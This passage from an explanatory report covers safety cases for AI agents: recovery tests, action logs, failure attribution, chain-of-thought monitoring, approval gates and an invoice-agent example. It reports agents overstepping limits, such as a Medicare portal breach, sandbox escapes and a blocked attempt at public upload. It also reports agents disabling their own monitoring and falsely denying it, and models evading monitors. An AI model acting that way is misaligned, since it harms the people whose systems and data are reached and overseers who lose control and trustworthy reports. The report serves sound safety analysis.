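To show with 95% confidence that recovery fails less than a fraction *p* of the time, a tester needs about 3 divided by *p* tests with no failures. For a 5% limit, the exact number is 59. The tester has to set the number of tests beforehand and count every result. If one test fails, supporting the 5% claim takes 93 tests with only that failure. A team that fixes the fault may restart the count, but rerunning the tests without a fix until 59 succeed in a row shows very little.

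The acceptable failure rate for an undo depends on how often it is needed. If a refund agent makes a wrong refund in one task out of 100, and the undo fails less than 5% of the time, then fewer than one task in 2,000 leaves a wrong refund in place. This calculation holds only if the undo is no more likely to fail when the agent has made a mistake. That was not the case in the PocketOS incident, where the deletion also removed the backups.

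#### Repeats of the same scenario

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester refunds the same $40 order 59 times and reverses the refund successfully each time. These tests are good evidence that a refund of that order can be reversed, but they would all miss a bug that affects only orders paid partly by gift card or orders the customer has already disputed with the bank.

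In one of Xu's experiments, the complete version duplicated nothing in 100 trials with lost or delayed responses. But the trials reused 12 cases, and 12 independent successes support only a claim that the duplicate rate is below 22%, whereas 100 would support a claim of below 3%. Even the 22% figure is generous, because Xu invented the cases rather than drawing them from real work.

The comparison with the unprotected version weakens in the same way. Treating every trial as independent, Xu calculated a probability of about 8 in 10²⁰ that chance alone would produce such a large difference. Counted by case, the complete version did better in eight cases and tied in four, which raises the probability to about 0.8%, or up to 10% after allowing for the 13 comparisons in that experiment. Xu gives this second calculation only as an illustration. The protection probably works, but the evidence is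 much weaker than 100 independent trials would provide. Xu got the same counts on Windows and Linux, which shows that the software behaves consistently but adds no new cases.

UndoBench also has few independent tasks. Its 2,880 pairs come from 12 workflows, and the researchers acknowledge that more repeats do not add independent tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster when calculating uncertainty, so that 20 runs of one task don't count as 20 tasks.

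Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much an agent varies, since a model may check before retrying on one run and not on the next. They add little when testing an undo program that does the same thing every time. For such a program, the tester should vary conditions that might matter, such as the type of payment, when the fault occurs, the age of the record, and whether somebody else has changed it. A team testing an undo for draft invoices may be able to list nearly all of the relevant situations. For a tool that runs any database command, the list is endless, which is a good reason to give the agent a narrower tool.

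### Recovery drills

Benchmarks run on simulated services where everything needed for recovery is in place. In a real company, backups may have stopped weeks ago, or the only person with the password may be on holiday. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use recovery drills, in which staff practise recovering from a failure, to find such problems.

In a drill for a refund agent, the organiser might copy the live system into a separate environment and make 40 wrong refunds there without telling the staff on duty which orders they affect. The staff then have to notice the problem, stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, find the wrong refunds in the log, and reverse them without disturbing correct ones. The organiser times each step and compares the final records with a list made beforehand.

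The drill should use the backups, permissions and people that the company would rely on in a real incident. PocketOS could have used such a drill to find out where its backups were and who could restore them. If recovery depends on a supplier, the drill should include contacting the supplier and timing its reply.

Drills are too rare to establish a failure rate. A company that succeeds in every quarterly drill for a year can claim only that recovery fails less than 53% of the time. Automated tests have to supply the failure rate, while drills check the assumptions behind it, such as that a usable backup exists.

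A single failed drill can disprove an assumption about recovery, but a successful drill is evidence only until the system changes. For example, a company that had practised with Replit's old one-click rollback would need a new drill.

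## Can an agent's actions be explained?

Suppose staff in a recovery drill find one of the wrong refunds, $180 for a lamp that the customer never sent back. The engineers will ask which messages the agent read, which tools it called and what those tools returned. A safety reviewer will ask why the model chose to refund the money, in case it does so again. If the agent had refused a refund instead, the customer would want a reason they could check and dispute. People call all of these answers explanations, but each needs different evidence and supports different claims in a safety case.

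| Explanation | Example | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what happened | The agent read a complaint, looked up the order and called the refund tool | Staff can reconstruct any refund and find others like it | The agent will not repeat the mistake |
| Account of why the model chose it | The complaint outweighed the missing return scan | The agent will treat similar cases in a similar way | Staff can find and reverse the refund |
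| Reason for the person affected | "You asked 41 days after delivery, and the limit is 30 days" | A customer can challenge a wrong fact | This fact is what led the model to refuse |

The reason given to the customer must name the fact and the rule behind the decision, so that the customer can reply, for example, that the parcel came three weeks ago. It does not have to describe the inside of the model. The company can test the reason by correcting the delivery date and rerunning the decision several times. If the agent still refuses, the date did not determine the outcome, and the customer has been disputing the wrong fact. The safety case also needs evidence that staff with the power to change the decision read the customer's reply.

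### What an action record has to contain

An action record is the stored account of what an agent did. To reconstruct the $180 refund, the company needs at least:

- **Inputs:** everything the model received before it acted, including the customer's message, its standing instructions and any notes from earlier sessions.
- **Sources:** the documents and database rows the agent retrieved, as they stood at that moment. A link to the refund policy is not enough if somebody edits the policy later.
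- **Tool calls and results:** each request with its exact contents, the reply, and any error.
- **Versions:** the model, the prompts, the tools and their settings.
- **Permissions:** the credential the agent used, what it allowed at the time, and on whose behalf the agent was acting.
- **Approvals:** who approved the action, when, and what they saw before they did.

An explanation of an agent's actions can easily leave out on whose behalf it acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote in 2026, describes an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and gets the agent to approve payments. The log looks normal because every payment carries the agent's trusted identity.

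Many logs hold only what the agents wrote and leave out what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind STRATUS, measured how much this matters. Their collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full inputs, outputs, tool logs and settings. Experts marked where each run went wrong, and an AI investigator then tried to find the same place with more or less of the record available.

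| What the investigator could see | Found the right agent or component | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the system's settings and design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The ability to rerun the system from a suspect step, with something changed, raised the figure for steps to 33%. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher, but they would still be unable to read inputs that nobody saved.

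The record also has to cover the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, and found that in 26 of the 58 runs by one system, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the people who labelled the collection had blamed an agent other than the coordinator.

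### Why the agent must not be able to edit the record

The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted, and checking agents' reports against other systems' logs.

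To show that an agent can't alter its logs, a safety case can include a test in which someone tries to change or delete a log entry with every credential that the agent holds or, like the PocketOS agent, could find. The software that carries out the tool calls, or the system that receives them, should write the entries. A log that the agent can rewrite is little more reliable than the agent's own account, even if the law requires the company to keep logs.

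An agent's account of its own actions can be false, as a case at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the company described two recent incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Unlike the Replit agent's false statement about recovery, this denial concerned the agent's own conduct and the controls meant to catch it. A company that had asked only the agent would have believed that its monitoring was intact.

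OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. So it could establish what the agents had done, and that one of them had falsely denied it, but not why.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

Records are harder to use when several agents share a job. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another looks up the details and a third carries it out. Each agent has its own log, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error.

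Researchers call the search for a failure's cause "failure attribution". The standard test is Who&When, released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. When it came out, the best accuracy by an AI model was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer methods do better by organising the record before a model judges it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first identifies which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it spread, and uses a model to judge which correction would have saved the run. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, another compared them at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five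 when the correct answer was six. The retrieved table included the missing film, so the method traced the error to the comparison at step 16 rather than the final answer, as the human labellers had.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following the handovers between agents and any distinctive numbers or names that recur, so the language model has less to read. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps in a run by their wording, without using a language model.

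Who&When is small, so several groups have built larger tests. *Who&When Pro*, from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs. The researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they know where each failure began. LongRCA, another test from 2026, has 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The best scores vary greatly between tests:

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
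|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 runs from TraceElephant | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

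The high scores all come from inserted errors. RecordRoute found 88.5% of those but only 27.1% of the natural errors in TraceElephant. Two further results suggest that inserted errors leave marks that natural ones lack. RecordRoute still found about 87% of the inserted errors after the researchers hid the content words, so it probably relied more on the form of the records than on their meaning. On agent systems it had not trained on, it found the step with the error in 49.0% of runs, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the last step (49.4%). A safety case that cites an attribution tool should therefore use the tool's score on natural failures of the company's own agents.

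A stronger model does not clearly help find the step that caused a failure. With Luo and colleagues' method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step on Who&When about as often as the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash (46.2% against 46.7%). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) prompted a range of models directly and found that larger models were not consistently better.

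#### When experts disagree about the cause

Some of the low scores may reflect uncertainty about the right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts examined 289 failed runs and disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of them. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. When the researchers sampled models several times, the answers matched the views of different experts. They conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by allowing only one right answer.

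Experts agree more in some kinds of work than in others. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on 400 failed customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 much longer programming runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The customer-service agents had a written policy to follow, which probably made mistakes easier to identify. A company's investigators may also agree more often if it writes down its refund rules.

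Which step gets blamed also depends on how blame is defined. Suppose one agent invents a figure and a second agent, whose job is to check figures, lets it through. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved at that point. Deng and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here would be the invented figure. Wang and colleagues examined 88 Who&When runs and, in 37 of them, traced the error to an earlier step than the one the labellers had marked, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption.

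A short list of likely causes may be enough for an investigator. On 126 runs averaging about nine steps, the three steps that RecordRoute ranked most suspicious included the one labelled as the cause of the failure 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three steps chosen at random. When Deng and colleagues passed their diagnoses to a system that improves agents' instructions, the agents' accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points more than without the diagnoses. These results support a claim that staff can narrow down the cause of a failure, but not that software will find it.

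The record can also help before a run fails. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even if the AI model's counts are rough, they suggest adding a simple safeguard, a separate checker that reads the record while the agent works and can stop it.

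### Does written reasoning explain the choice?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. The chain of thought looks like an account of why the model made its choice. It is faithful if it includes what influenced the choice. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a spending limit. An incomplete chain of thought can still give the reader enough information to raise an alarm.

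*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning using multiple-choice questions, asked with and without a hidden hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

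Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current agents. They do show how to weigh this kind of evidence, with the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Take the claim that no hint influenced an answer, and assume that a model never mentions a hint it did not use. Reasoning with no mention of a hint then appears 100% of the time if the claim is true and, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 75% of the time if it is false:

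(1 − 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.14

Reasoning that mentions a hint is strong evidence that the hint played a part, but reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The same would be true of an agent's reasoning about a refund.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This weakens the argument that, although a model can copy a hinted answer without thinking, it has to write out its reasoning on long and difficult tasks.

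OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text. A company that rents a model cannot influence its pretraining, and the written reasoning may become less informative with each stronger version. A company that relies on a monitor reading the agent's reasoning therefore has to retest the monitor with each new version.

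The institute still considers the reasoning worth reading because other methods cannot yet fully replace it. In its simulated tests, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. An operator should therefore keep the reasoning in the action record when the supplier provides it, and label it as text the model produced, not as the reason for the action.

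### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it works, which could in principle reveal influences that the model never writes down. The agencies' guidance recommends interpretability tools for understanding the reasoning behind agents' decisions, but these tools can't yet provide much of the evidence a safety case needs.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms and had shifted its focus to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more practical, and Anthropic is building monitors with them and already runs these in production. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be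 a primary line of defence.

A company could cite such a monitor as one more way to notice problems. It could not use the monitor to show that the model had no hidden reason for a refund, because a tool that misses some things proves little when it finds nothing. The evidence would usually have to come from the model's supplier, since a customer who sends requests to a rented model has no access to its internal activity. The supplier would need to report how often the monitor misses what it is meant to catch, and on what kinds of task.

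### Are a record and testing enough?

A company could argue that it does not need to know the model's reasons, since it does not know the real reasons of its human clerks either. It limits what clerks can spend, keeps receipts, checks samples of their work and corrects what goes wrong. On this view, a complete record and well-tested behaviour are enough for an agent too.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices of up to $5,000 each into accounts on an approved list, and it pays $1,850 for a $1,580 order. Staff can see the order, the invoice and the payment request in the record. They can prevent a repeat without knowing whether the model misread a digit or inferred that the price had gone up. They can change the payment software to reject any amount that differs from the order, test the change with mismatched invoices, and search the records for earlier overpayments. The claim that the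 agent cannot pay more than the order amount then depends on the software check, so it would hold for any model.

The same agent also decides which invoices to pay first when cash is short. After three months, one supplier complains that it is nearly always paid late. Every payment was for the right amount and the records are complete, but the company can't tell from this whether the agent is treating the supplier unfairly. It can check by rerunning the past decisions with only the supplier's name changed. If the payment order changes by more than the agent's usual variation, the name is affecting the agent's decisions, whatever reasons it gave in writing.

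So a behavioural test can show whether an agent acted for a suspected reason, but an influence that nobody suspects is harder to find. For example, a rival supplier might hide a request for priority in its invoices. If this changes one decision in 1,000, a test of 300 typical decisions has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of missing it. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so even a much larger test might not resemble real use.

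The company can remove the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, pay invoices by due date. If it prefers to keep the agent's judgement, perhaps because some small suppliers cannot afford to wait, the safety case has to list the agent's unexplained preferences as an open defeater. Suppliers also need a reason they can dispute for each delay.

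## What protects people when an action cannot be undone?

A train crash or a fatal overdose can't be undone, so safety engineers have long had to argue that a system prevents such harm. They also argue that when something fails, the system reaches a safe state, a condition it can stay in without unacceptable danger. A company whose agent sends money or patient data needs the same kind of argument for every action it can't reverse.

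### Safe states

In a fail-safe design, the failure itself puts the system in a safe state. A train's air brakes come on when the pipe that controls them loses pressure, so a burst hose stops the train. The valve in the infusion pump described earlier closes when the power fails.

Some systems have no safe state. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it has to keep flying after a fault. Designers give it several engines with separate controls, and the safety case has to show that no single fault can disable them all.

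When an automated car can no longer handle the driving, regulations require it to try to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping at the roadside. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may still be dangerous.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stopped cars causing trouble. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026 a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew. The reports don't show how often this happens, but they show that a stop can move the danger from the passengers to somebody else.

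Restarting is also risky. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely when a remote operator makes this check, because the operator may be watching several cars, have incomplete data, and need to act suddenly after hours with little to do.

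### When stopping does harm

The pump's safety case included a claim that the pump stops within two seconds if the drug flows too fast. This protects most patients from an overdose. But some patients in intensive care depend on norepinephrine, a drug that keeps their blood pressure up. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* explains that the body clears norepinephrine quickly, so these patients need a constant flow. Even the brief change in flow when nurses replace one pump with another can destabilise the circulation, and *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) reports that this happens often.

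For these patients, a pump that stops replaces one hazard with another. Nurses can change pumps by setting up a full second pump at the same rate, opening its line and only then closing the old one. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

A stopped pump also sounds an alarm, and the patient's safety then depends on somebody responding. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, note that staff who hear too many alarms respond less and struggle to pick out the critical ones.

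Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent is paying 400 employees, and a monitor halts it after 250 because some amounts look wrong. The halt prevents more wrong payments, but it doesn't recover those already made, and it leaves 150 people without their wages. The safe state for this agent must therefore include a list of who has been paid and someone who can pay the rest on time.

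The guide *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) asks hospital leaders to decide, before each agent goes live, what makes it pause automatically, who can pause and restart it, how staff will do the work in the meantime, and how often they will test the pause switch. It recommends rehearsing the pause, because the replacement procedure may need someone who isn't there at night.

A safety case should treat this as a separate claim. The York pattern in Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026) has one branch for safety within the intended setting and another for safety outside it. The second branch needs evidence that the system detects when it has left the setting and that its strategy for minimising risk there works. For the payroll agent, this might mean showing that it stops when it encounters an untested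 currency and that staff then take over before payday.

### Keeping the irreversible step away from the agent

The surest protection is to deny the agent permission to take the action. The hospital guide gives the example of an agent that asks insurers to approve treatments. It needs to read a patient's list of conditions but doesn't need to change the medication list, so its credentials shouldn't allow that. Many commercial tools request broad access anyway because it makes them easier to install.

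This option assumes that the agent can reach only what its own credentials allow, which was false for PocketOS. Agents also look for other routes when a permitted one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. A permission test therefore has to cover what the agent can do after its normal route fails.

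If the work needs an action that cannot be undone, the company can often give the agent a reversible version. For example, the agent drafts an email and a person sends it, or the agent moves a file to a holding folder and a person empties the folder. Adobe's agents propose changes to its pricing pages, and engineers review them before they go live.

A draft protects people only if somebody reads it before it goes out. If an agent writes 300 drafts a day, staff may press "send" without reading them, and drafting is then no different from an approval gate.

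### Delays, caps and rehearsals

A company can also delay an action for a fixed time, during which anyone with the authority can cancel it. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours. The system that carries out the action has to enforce the delay, whichever route the request takes. Railway's delay did not cover every route at first.

The hold must also be longer than it takes to notice a mistake, because the action goes ahead when the hold ends, even if nobody has looked at it. If an accountant reviews payments every Monday, a 24-hour hold stops almost none of the mistakes the agent makes on a Tuesday. Some actions, such as an urgent medication order, can't wait at all.

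Caps limit the damage instead. For an agent that can pay money, the largest possible loss before anyone notices is:

limit per payment × payments allowed per day × days until discovery

With limits of $200 per payment and 50 payments a day, a fault that staff discover after 14 days can cost up to $140,000, compared with $10,000 if they discover it after one day. The limits have to cover all agents and accounts together, or an agent could split a large payment into smaller ones and send them through several routes.

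Caps work badly when harm doesn't grow with size or number. A single email can disclose a patient's diagnosis, and a single wrong dose can kill. A cap on the number of emails would still limit the harm from mass mailings, but the safety case could not use it to show that the first email is harmless.

Rehearsing an action on a copy works best when software can check the effects. For example, before an agent deletes old customer records, it can run the deletion on a copy of the database, and a program can compare the number of deleted rows with the number expected. This depends on the copy matching the live system and on nobody changing the live records before the real run. A copy also can't show how a customer will react to an email.

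The rehearsal must not reach the outside world. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August 2026 that their models had got out of test environments during cyber-security evaluations. The Anthropic and Meta environments had internet access by mistake. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A safety case that relies on rehearsal therefore needs evidence that the test environment is sealed.

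### Do people catch bad requests?

An approval gate relies on the person approving to notice a bad request. Official guidance recommends approval for irreversible actions, so it matters whether approvers do notice.

In its February study of agents in use, Anthropic estimated that 73% of its customers' tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It treats the 73% as an upper bound because its classification sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The estimate also doesn't show whether the person was paying attention.

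Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so we can't conclude much from this rate alone. In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an artificial environment and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and the dangerous command never ran.

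Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

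If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 110 dangerous commands would still have run, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that the classifier missed. That 5% is only six commands, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same commands. A safety case that multiplied their failure rates as though the checks were independent would overstate the protection.

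The formula for weighing evidence gives a similarly poor result. Suppose people approve every harmless command, and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The weight of an approval as evidence that a command is harmless is then:

(1 − 0.864) / (1 + 0.864) ≈ 0.07

Approvals gave even less protection in long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

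Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, and an accountant might check a company payment more carefully than they checked the commands. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these testers still approved most of the dangerous commands.

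Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data.

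#### Why attention fades

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's output. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), says that people are especially prone to it when busy, and that it gets worse as the system becomes more accurate. A clinician who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row will examine the next one less carefully. A better agent can therefore make human review less reliable, unless the company keeps the reviewer alert.

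People also switch off the check. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

Anthropic's February study offers a more favourable interpretation. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules requiring approval for every action.

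This works for programming, where people can usually test a change before release. It helps much less with an email or a payment, because the interruption comes after the action. For irreversible actions, a person or an automated system has to check the request first.

#### Would fewer requests help?

Critics of approval gates argue that constant requests train people to click through them. Defenders reply that a gate should cover only a few actions, so that each request is rare enough to get attention. This looks practical because only 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's data are irreversible. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already works in a similar way, letting the agent write all his code without asking but reviewing each item that touches another team's work.

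Two results support the defenders. Testers did better early in a session, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may look harder at a plan because it describes the whole job and comes up less often. But they may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

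The experiment is also evidence against the defenders' view. About five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so having fewer requests is probably not enough. Requests also may not be rare in work such as paying invoices, and the replay described earlier produced more than one per ordinary run.

The hospital guide suggests making each request easier to judge by showing reviewers the agent's reasons as well as the proposed action, and giving them enough time to check both. For an invoice, that could mean showing the order next to the payment and highlighting any difference. The guide also treats a near-zero rejection rate as a possible warning that reviewers have stopped checking.

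A company can use Anthropic's method to test its own gate. It can slip invented wrong payments into the queue, make sure that they can't go through, and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse 45 out of 60, the company has to assume in its safety case that the gate misses about a quarter of wrong payments of that kind, and other controls must cover those. The same applies to an automated classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier in Claude Code with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

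Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. In the experiment, manual approval was the weaker check, so the system would have switched to it just when the agent kept attempting risky actions. A company whose agent can take irreversible actions could have it stop instead, if stopping is safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

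### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI test and had to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public page without a password.

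The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
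|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

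OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, as TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports. The government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

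Staff could delete the test file, but nobody could undo the agent's reading of the other files. Even if OpenAI deleted its copies, the Australian government would have to take its word that none remained. A safety case should therefore treat any disclosure of confidential data as irreversible, even when the agent changes nothing.

Several of the usual controls would have missed this breach. Limiting the agent's credentials would not have helped, because it didn't need any. An approval gate for payments, deletions and messages would not have covered a request to a public statistics page, which looks like ordinary reading. The breach also happened during a test. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the agent, could have blocked the portal. If the task required the portal, a monitor could have paused the agent when it kept trying after a refusal.

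The delay mattered because some harm was still preventable. The flaw remained open for at least 88 days, and other attackers could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had shrunk to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Had the files contained patient records, the patients would have gone almost three months without a warning to watch for fraud.

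How much an early warning helps depends on what has leaked. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents had also found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system. The owner can cancel a key and make the leaked copy useless, but only after learning about the leak. Nobody can cancel a leaked diagnosis, so a safety case for that kind of data can't count on a quick response and has to show that the agent never gets access.

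## What would a complete case for one workflow contain?

Suppose an online grocer wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery receipt, update supplier records, schedule payments and email suppliers. All numbers about the grocer and its agent are invented, while numbers from real studies appear with the study's name.

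The grocer receives 1,000 invoices a day, every day of the year. Clerks currently handle them, and last year they made 12 wrong payments that the grocer never got back.

### The top claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems with physical bodies, recommends that a top claim name the model version, tasks, tools, setting, authority and acceptable risk. The grocer's claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

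- **Top claim:** From 1 March to 31 May 2027, configuration 7 of the invoice agent is acceptably safe for handling invoices of up to $5,000 from the grocer's approved suppliers.
- **Configuration 7:** This is one dated version of the model, with its instructions, tools and permissions.
- **Limits:** The agent can schedule at most $750,000 of payments a day, and each payment waits three days before it goes to the bank. Clerks handle larger invoices and new suppliers.
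- **Acceptably safe:** The grocer permanently loses no more than 12 wrong payments a year and no more than $1 million through any single fault. No supplier receives another supplier's confidential data, and no correct payment is late because of the agent.

The figure of 12 comes from the clerks' record, so this part is what Lee and colleagues call a marginal claim. A reviewer could object that one year is a short record, since chance alone could have produced 8 or 16 instead.

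The claim applies only to this company and its accounts system. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another. If the grocer bought a bakery chain that used different accounting software, it would have to run new tests there.

### Hazards and actions

The grocer's staff identify five hazards:

- The agent pays the wrong amount, pays twice, or pays for goods that never arrived.
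- The agent pays a fraudster.
- The agent corrupts a supplier record that later payments depend on.
- The agent emails one supplier's prices or bank details to another.
- The agent holds back a correct payment, and a small supplier runs out of cash.

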